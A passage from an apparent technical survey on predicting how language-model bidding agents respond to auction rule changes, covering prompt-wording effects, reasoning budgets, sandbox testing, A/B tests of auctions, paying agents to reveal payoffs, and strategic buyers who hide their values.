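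None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably bid close to theory in a clearly described single-item auction, since GPT-5 already did. It is less clear how they handle unusual wording, uncertain values or a long history of bids.

### Wording and interface as part of the rule

A rule enters the profit formula only through the chance of winning, x(b), and the average payment, p(b). For a language-model agent, the analyst must also consider how the platform describes the rule and asks for a bid.

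*Engineering Simplicity* tested a short explanation that included the sentence "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." Across the four older models, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. A longer explanation of what happens after a winning and a losing bid reduced the error to $1.29. Prompting the models to think about how others would bid raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. The two reductions were each statistically significant before correcting for all twenty wordings tested, but narrowly missed significance afterward.

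The same wording can also help one model and hurt another. When Shah and colleagues described a sealed bid as an automatic exit price on an imaginary clock, GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. If a platform rewrote its help page this way, GPT-4o's bids would rise and Gemini's would fall. If the platform inferred values from those bids, it would wrongly conclude that some advertisers' values had risen and others' had fallen.

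Studies of other games have found similar effects:

- Gharagozlou (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, used published data on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. Describing a game as sharing between friends instead of business raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points, with the same payoffs.
- *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku three descriptions of a bluffing game. The choice of description had the largest effect of any robustness test in the study, although there were only ten games per condition.
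- *MEMO* (2026) described a simple poker game in five styles, including a gladiator fight and a spy mission. The ranking of the models depended on the style.

How well a model bids also depends on how long its operator lets it reason. Khaleti and colleagues gave six small open models menus of five or seven bids under first-price rules, and the models only had to find the bid with the highest expected profit. When the researchers stopped the reasoning after 768 tokens (word fragments), the models achieved between 42% and 85% of the improvement that a calculator would have brought over bidding without reasoning. The researchers also tested five of the models with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and those models achieved 91% to 100%.

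The models' wrong answers leaned towards the highest bid on the menu. If an operator cuts the token limit to save money, its agent will tend to bid more, and an analyst who assumes optimal bidding will infer a higher value. The way the software asks for the answer also affects the results. For the weakest model, marking the end of the reasoning before asking for a choice raised the figure at 768 tokens from 42% to 84%.

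### When demand changes without warning

A forecast also needs to include how quickly an agent will adapt. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language-model seller competing against three simple pricing programs. In each of about 80 rounds, the sellers offered each of 24 customers a product with three adjustable features and a price. The language model had to learn each customer's tastes from which offers won. Between rounds 31 and 40, half of the customers swapped their preferences for two of the features, and the sellers received no notice.

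By the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro's win rate with these customers was on average 3 percentage points higher than before the swap. Claude Opus 4.6 was still 12 points below its earlier peak, and GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 19 points below theirs. Those last two had improved fastest before the swap, so how fast an agent learned the original market was a poor predictor of how it would handle a new one.

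The models noticed their losses within a few rounds, according to their notes. Those that failed to recover settled on one new theory about a customer and kept adjusting it slightly. Even Opus 4.6, which earned the most profit overall, headed a list of its offers "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE".

Ahmed and colleagues ran the same test with *bandit algorithms*, which learn which options work by trying them. One of these, Thompson sampling, randomly guesses how good each option is, based on past results, and picks the option with the highest guess. With a separate copy for each customer, Thompson sampling took about 30 rounds to return to its earlier win rate of 78%. The best language models took 5 to 10 rounds, but others never recovered. Thompson sampling also earned more than six of the eleven language models did at their standard settings. An analyst therefore can't assume that a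 language model will adapt faster than a simple learning algorithm, or that it will adapt at all.

The operator's choice of model and reasoning setting also made a large difference here. GPT-5.4 earned $266 with reasoning set to "none" and $1,936 with it set to "high". With no reasoning, it missed profit mostly by losing customers it could have served profitably, while with high reasoning it won most of these customers but charged them too little. Upgrading to a newer model could also reduce earnings. Opus 4.7 earned $1,001 at its standard settings, compared with $2,769 for Opus 4.6.

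In this experiment, customers' tastes changed while the auction rules stayed the same. A platform can announce a new rule, so agents may not have to infer it from their losses. They would still have to learn how their rivals respond, and the experiment is more relevant to that.

### Running the same model in a sandbox

If a platform knows which model an agent uses, it can run that model in a *sandbox*, a simulated market with no real money, and assign the values and record the bids under the old and new rules. It does not need to assume that the agent is in equilibrium or has low regret.

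Suppose the platform finds that GPT-4o bids 82% of its value under first-price rules and 88% under second-price rules. A real first-price bid of 20 then implies a value of 24.4 and a bid of about 21.5 after the switch. Equilibrium inversion would have put both the value and the new bid at 30.

Such tests are cheap. Shah and colleagues simulated more than 1,000 auctions with over 5,000 GPT-4o bidders for less than $400. The models also behave quite consistently given the same input. In *Engineering Simplicity*, about 40% of the sealed-bid plans exactly duplicated another plan by the same model for the same value and wording.

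More elaborate sandboxes let agents search, negotiate and trade. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which is open source, models differed considerably in performance, and the gaps widened as the market became more complex. A simple auction test may therefore understate how differently two agents will respond to a change in a real market. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market with 100 agents and saves its state, so researchers can restart from the same point with a different model running 20 of the agents, or with different actions available on the platform. A platform could test a rule change the same way, starting every agent with the same goods and trading history.

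The main limitation is that the platform may not know which model the agent runs on. A single logged bid of 20 could have come from GPT-4o, in which case the next bid will be 21.5, or from GPT-5-mini, in which case the agent's value is 30 and its next bid will also be 30.

Even a platform that knows which model is bidding can misjudge its values, because the owner's instructions are private. *Engineering Simplicity* told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act like someone who would pay $6 for a coin toss worth either $0 or $10. Haiku then bid an average of $8.40 above its value in second-price auctions, although bidding its value was still best for someone who enjoys risk. With an average value of $24.50, its bids would average about $33. A platform that had tested Haiku only with ordinary instructions would overestimate the values by more than a third.

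The platform can instead test many plausible instructions and report a range. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) offers a model for this by writing the same persona as prose, as a list and as a table, and separately describing the same game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms. Suppose that, depending on the instructions, a model bids 80% to 90% of its value under the old rules and 85% to 95% under the new ones. A logged bid of 20 then implies a value between 22.2 and 25, and a new bid between 18.9 and 23.8. This range depends on which instructions the platform tests, and an owner may have written one that the platform did not consider.

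A platform that hosts other companies' agents may be able to read their reasoning, which helps to predict the current bid. In *Engineering Simplicity*, when a model's plan named an amount, the bid nearly always matched it. The reasoning is less useful for predicting how agents will respond to a new description, because the explanations that improved the bids hardly changed the reasons the models gave. Khaleti and colleagues also found that models sometimes calculated the profit from every option correctly and then chose a worse one.

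Real agents also use information that a sandbox lacks, such as the advertiser's remaining budget, brand goals and notes from earlier auctions. The platform could ask operators to connect their own agents to the sandbox, which would preserve the agents' private instructions. The platform would then have to replace the sales data each agent uses to work out its value, and an agent that also reads the real data may not act on the assigned value.

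## Learning payoffs by experiments and payments

A platform can test copies of an agent in a sandbox, but it makes up the values those copies use. To learn the real agent's value, the platform can put that agent in a different auction some of the time or pay it to act differently.

### Testing a new auction on a small share of traffic

Alaei and colleagues doubt that advertisers notice new rules that apply to only 1% of auctions. *A/B Testing of Auctions* (Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov, 2016) shows that a small test is enough if bidders are fully rational. Bidders bid before the platform decides which rule applies, so a rational bidder responds to the mixture of the two auctions.

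A simple comparison of revenue in the two groups can be badly wrong. Suppose two bidders have values equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The platform normally sells one slot to the higher bidder, who pays their own bid. In 10% of auctions, it tests selling two equally good slots, so both bidders win and pay their bids.

| | One slot | Two slots |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per auction during the test | 0.287 | 0.417 |
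| Revenue per auction if used every time | 0.333 | 0 |

If the platform adopted the two-slot auction, nobody would have to compete and bids would fall to zero, even though the auction appears to earn 45% more in the test. The test itself lowers average revenue across both groups from 0.333 to 0.300, because bidders who sometimes win without competing bid less in every auction.

Chawla and colleagues instead sort all the bids and average them with weights that depend only on the definitions of the two auctions. If the bids are in equilibrium for the mixture of the two auctions, this estimates what either auction would earn on its own, without first estimating the bidders' values. In an ideal test, where each group's bids are in equilibrium for its own auction, cutting the test share from 10% to 0.1% makes the statistical error ten times larger. The error bound for the weighted average depends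 on the test share ε only through log(1/ε), which triples with the same cut. The dependence is this weak because the new auction slightly affects every bid, so all the bids carry some information about it.

Bidders who fail to notice the test may do little harm to the analyst's estimates. With two slots in 1% of auctions, for example, a bidder with a value of 0.8 should lower its bid from 0.400 to 0.395. Ignoring the test costs it about 0.015% of its profit, so a real advertiser would probably not react. An analyst who wrongly assumed that bids had adjusted would overestimate each value by only 0.005. The harm could be greater with bidders who almost never win under the old rules. Their bids matter to them only in the test auctions, so they can bid almost anything without a noticeable loss, and the analyst learns little from their bids.

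The method covers first-price auctions and auctions where losers also pay, but not the generalized second-price auction, which can have several equilibria, or none in which higher values always lead to higher bids. A later version, *Mechanism Redesign* (Chawla, 2017), also looks for auctions that maximize revenue while still producing bids from which the platform can estimate the revenue of any alternative. *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing for First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2023) estimates the revenue effect of extending a tested change to a whole market. It also assumes equilibrium, and it considers a change in the items' value to buyers rather than in the auction rules.

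### Paying an agent to switch

A platform can measure a hidden payoff by offering a bonus for an action the agent does not usually take. In the earlier first-price example, a rival bids 2, 4, 6 and 8 in turn and the agent always bids 5. If the agent can choose from 3, 5, 7 and 9 and has no regret, its log implies a value between 7 and 11. Suppose the platform pays it a bonus whenever it bids 7. Bidding 7 instead of 5 wins an extra quarter of the rounds and costs an extra 2.75 a round on average, so an agent with value v needs a bonus of 2.75 − v/4 to switch. If it switches at 0.25, its value is 10. The platform can then forecast revenue of 5 a round from a second-price auction if the rival's bids stay the same, whereas the log alone gave a range of 3 to 5.

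A low-regret agent may switch late after a payment changes. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the higher total payoff so far, and values action A at 0.3 more per round than action B. The platform pays a bonus of 0.5 for B for 100 rounds, which puts B ahead by 20. It then lowers the bonus to 0.25. A is now better by 0.05 per round, but its total takes 400 rounds to catch up with B's. A platform that watched for only 100 rounds after the change would still see the agent choosing B, and would wrongly conclude that the gap in value between A and B is less than 0.25.

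The problem can be much worse for an observer who cannot pay and can only vary its own moves. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which finding the best strategy against a mean-based learner takes exponentially many rounds, because the history must grow by a constant factor for each new observation. If the history doubles each time, twenty observations take about a million rounds. In the same games, finding the best strategy against a learner with no swap regret takes far fewer rounds.

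*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that doesn't require waiting for a switch. It starts with the same payment for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent took and raises the others, keeping the total fixed. In the example, the extra payment for B grows while the agent plays A and shrinks while it plays B. The extra payment may pass 0.3 and come back, but its average over all rounds approaches 0.3. If the average stayed above 0.3, always playing B would have been better, so a low-regret agent would have to play B most of the time, and the payment for B would fall.

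### What the measurements cost and what they miss

The number of rounds this takes grows as 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted error in the payoffs. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. If an agent's total regret after T rounds can be as large as C√T, any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and C = 1, reducing the error to 0.01 takes at least 2,500 rounds, and reducing it to 0.001 takes at least 250,000. For software that changes its bids once an hour, 2,500 rounds take about 15 weeks.

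The payments are also expensive. In Zhang and colleagues' method, they average 1 across the actions, which is the most the agent could earn from the game itself. The minimum a platform must spend is proportional to the minimum number of rounds, so even a more economical scheme would have to pay for a long experiment.

Experiments and payments cannot reveal the part of an agent's payoff that depends only on what the other agents do, because that part doesn't change how the agent's own actions compare. For example, a platform can learn how much more an advertiser gains from a high bid than from a low one, but not how much the advertiser loses when a rival's ad appears, if that loss is the same whatever the advertiser bids. The loss would matter if the new rules let the advertiser's bid affect whether the rival's ad appears.

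The method also measures payoffs under the current rules. A new auction format changes the payoff of every bid, so the platform still needs the profit formula to infer a value from the measured differences and use it to forecast the agent's response.

If payments are impossible, a platform can recommend actions and observe whether agents follow them. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can identify payoffs up to their scale and the same kind of added amount. For this to work, agents must sometimes choose each action that is at least as good as the recommended one. Each extra decimal place of precision then takes only a fixed number of further recommendations, rather than a hundred times as many rounds. If agents always choose the best action, more of the payoffs remains unknown. The method also requires agents to understand the recommendations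 and respond correctly at once, which is a much stronger assumption than low regret.

### Does the agent remember earlier bonuses?

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, also search for the bonus at which an agent switches. They give each test its own label, called a *context*, and assume that the agent keeps a separate learning state for each context, so it starts each new test with no memory of earlier bonuses.

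If the gap between A and B could be anything from 0 to 1 and C = 1, the search proceeds as follows:

1. Pay 0.25 for B for 256 rounds in one context, and 0.75 for B for 256 rounds in another.
2. If the agent picks B at least three quarters of the time, conclude that the gap is below the bonus plus a small margin. If it picks B at most a quarter of the time, conclude that the gap is above the bonus minus the margin. Otherwise, draw no conclusion.
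3. Repeat with two bonuses inside the remaining range, using longer tests as the range narrows.

At least one of the two bonuses is always far enough from the true gap to give a clear result, so each pair of tests removes at least a sixth of the range. The total number of rounds is again of order 1/ε². For a single agent, it grows linearly with the number of actions, while Zhang and colleagues' bound grows with the cube of that number.

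The separate learning states are essential. Consider an agent with a true gap of 0.3 that keeps one running total per action across all tests. Its first two pairs of tests give correct results, but the bonuses in them leave B's total ahead by about 333. The third pair starts with a bonus of 0.22, which is too small to make B worthwhile. The agent needs about 4,280 rounds to erase B's lead, and the test lasts 5,184. It therefore picks B 83% of the time, and the platform wrongly concludes that the gap is at most 0.24.

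Bidding software might keep separate records for each keyword, but there is no obvious reason for it to start afresh when a platform relabels a keyword. Yorulmaz and Başar name relaxing the assumption of low regret within each context as an important direction for future work. Zhang and colleagues' method for one agent works without this assumption, but their method for several agents also requires it. Otherwise, while the platform was studying the other agents, an agent could earn so much more than its best fixed action that low regret overall would not limit its behaviour for a long time afterwards.

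Both methods for several agents involve paying all but one to keep their actions fixed while testing the remaining agent, then repeating this for every combination of actions. With three advertisers and ten possible bids each, there are 1,000 combinations. A platform that trusts the profit formula could skip most of these tests, because a single valuation determines an advertiser's payoff from every bid.

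### Steering agents towards one outcome

Payments can also reduce the need for a forecast. In the two-seller example from the section on Swappa, sellers with an effective cost of 2.25 after a new fee might both charge 4 or both charge 8. A bonus of 0.01 a round for charging 4 would make 4 the better price whatever the rival did. Once both sellers charged 4, neither would gain by returning to 8, so the platform could withdraw the bonus.

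Yorulmaz and Başar's algorithm does this without knowing the payoffs in advance. It uses some rounds for bonus tests, about 32,000 of the first million, and the rest to recommend actions. When every agent follows the recommendations, each receives a small bonus. When any agent does not, those that followed receive a large payment as compensation. The large payments become rare as the agents learn to follow the recommendations.

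Over T rounds, average payments shrink towards zero roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8), and the platform's shortfall from its best equilibrium shrinks like T^(−1/4). Both rates are slow. Cutting the bound on average payments to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds, and total spending keeps growing even as the average falls. Zhang and colleagues also consider outcomes that require permanent payments. Paying permanently can be worthwhile if the platform gains more than it pays.

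Yorulmaz and Başar simulated a game in which two players each earn 1 if both hunt a stag and 0.6 if both hunt a hare. Hunting a stag alone earns nothing, so when both hunt hares, neither gains by switching alone. The simulated players learned to follow recommendations almost immediately, but the recommendations took longer to lead them to the better outcome of both hunting a stag. The players kept a separate learning state for recommendation rounds, so the simulation does not test the assumption that agents do this.

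### Exploiting a slow learner

An opponent can exploit some low-regret agents by changing its play halfway through. In Hartline's example, a leader chooses Up or Down and a mean-based learner has three actions. Each cell below lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the leader committed to a fixed mixture of Up and Down and the learner chose its best reply, the leader could earn at most 0. The leader earns more by playing Up for 1,000 rounds and then Down for 1,000.

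| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Totals for Left, Middle and Right at the end | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | Up | Left | 100, −1,000, 0 | 0 |
| 1,001–1,100 | Down | Left | 0, −900, 0 | 0 |
| 1,101–2,000 | Down | Right | −900, 0, 0 | 1,800 |

The learner earns 0 in total. No fixed action would have earned more, so it has no regret. But playing Middle instead of Right in the last 900 rounds would have earned it 900, so its swap regret is 0.45 a round. A learner with low swap regret would have moved to Middle soon after it started playing Right, because it would have evaluated Right only on the rounds in which it played Right.

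A platform could accidentally create the same pattern when it tests a rule. If Up is the old rule and Down is the new one, the platform earns 1.8 a round in the first 1,000 rounds after the change. If it then keeps the new rule, the learner moves to Middle and the platform loses 2 a round.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a leader facing a learner with low swap regret can earn no more than it could by committing to a fixed mixture. The same limit applies if the learner has low regret and only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret. Hartline adds that this protection can take effect very slowly. In one of his examples, a swap regret of 0.005 a round can let the leader gain an extra 0.5. The learner must meet stronger conditions if it has private information that changes from round to round, as an advertiser does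 when each user is worth a different amount. In repeated sales of this kind, a seller can take a mean-based buyer's entire profit.

### Buyers who hide their values

A buyer who expects the platform to learn from its choices has a reason to mislead it. Many auctions on advertising exchanges have only one bidder, so the reserve price effectively sets what that bidder pays. Suppose a buyer with a value of 0.8 faces a price of 0.6, and the seller will cut the price to 0.3 after a refusal. Accepting 0.6 earns the buyer 0.2 a round. Refusing once earns nothing in the first round and 0.5 in every later one, so after two rounds the buyer has earned 0.5 instead of 0.4.

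The log then shows a refusal at 0.6 and purchases at 0.3, which suggests a value between 0.3 and 0.6. The true value is 0.8. In a log of 1,000 rounds, the refusal implies an average regret of only 0.0002 per round at that value, but this is enough to make the minimum-regret estimate miss the true value.

Searching for a buyer's value by repeatedly halving the range is especially easy to manipulate. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) notes that one false refusal can push the offered prices below half the buyer's value. A buyer with a value of 1 can refuse a first price of 0.5 and see only lower prices from then on. Bonus tests have the same weakness, because an agent that expects larger bonuses later can refuse to switch when it should.

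*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) measures a seller's loss against what it would have earned from an honest buyer at the best fixed price. If the buyer values future profit as much as present profit, any pricing algorithm can lose an amount proportional to the number of rounds. The seller can do better if the buyer is impatient. For a buyer with a fixed value, one algorithm starts at the highest possible price and lowers it slightly after each refusal. Over 10,000 rounds, the suggested cut is about 1%, so the buyer would have to refuse about 70 times to halve the price. A buyer who mainly wants to advertise now will usually stop refusing before then.

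Amin and colleagues argue that many advertisers are impatient in this way. An ad for a product someone has just viewed soon loses its value, and an ad for a film is worth little long after the release. But a large firm that advertises every day for years has more to gain from waiting. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) presents bidding strategies for buyers who know that the seller will learn their values and then set prices accordingly.

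An ordinary low-regret algorithm does not plan ahead, so it will not hide a value by itself. Its owner, however, can enter a false value or choose software that does plan ahead. The platform can remove the incentive to hide values by using only other advertisers' bids to set each advertiser's prices. This works best with many similar advertisers. If a keyword has only one regular bidder, the platform may have no other bids to learn from.
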